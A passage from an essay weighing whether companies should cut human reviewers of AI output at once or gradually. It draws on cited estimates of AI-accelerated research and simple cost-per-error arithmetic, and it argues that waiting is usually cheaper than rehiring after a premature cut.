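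Finding better methods takes both labour from researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied the labour by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present multiple at perhaps ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better models then speed up the research further, progress keeps accelerating, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and METR understood that AI could not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of training. But Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck to progress. If Cotra is even partly right, a company that trains a new claims expert today is paying for a skill that will be obsolete before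 the trainee learns it.

The second part of the case is that many errors cost little. Suppose ten reviewers cost $1 million a year and make 12,000 checks, or about $83 each, and one check in twenty finds an error. The company then pays about $1,700 per error found. If the average error costs the company and its customers less than that, the company should stop checking, however AI develops. A retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions is probably in this position, and can reasonably cut its reviewers at once and correct mistakes when customers complain.

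### The case for waiting

The company could instead cut gradually, reducing its number of experts only as the need for them falls. In the basic calculation, it would then never have a gap. It would pay for 34 more units of checking than if it cut to 40 on the first day, which is equivalent to four months' pay for the original team. These are the same 34 units that the early cut would leave unchecked.

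If the need for staff halves every six months, waiting costs only two months' pay. Fast AI progress is therefore a poor reason to rush job cuts. If AI improves quickly, the company will eventually need fewer people, but it will also soon have proof of this. Waiting becomes expensive only if AI improves slowly, in which case the company still needs the people it kept.

A company that decides against a cut today can also make it next month, but if it goes ahead, it may be unable to reassemble an experienced team by then. Waiting a year to dismiss people who turn out to be unnecessary costs a year of their pay, but a company that dismisses people it needs has to pay for rehiring, misses errors they would have caught, and loses whatever they had learned that nobody wrote down. In payroll, insurance claims or weapons testing, where one error can be serious and may stay hidden for years, these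 losses are likely to be much larger than the year's pay.

Waiting also has problems. Staff who expect to lose their jobs may leave anyway, so the company may have to pay them to stay. Managers who like their departments as they are can delay the cut by asking for more tests. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance what result would justify the cut. For example, it could require the error rate to stay below the old one through two changes of model, as measured on a random sample by people who can do the job. Those who expect AI to surpass its checkers very soon should find this easy to accept, because they would expect to see the result within months.
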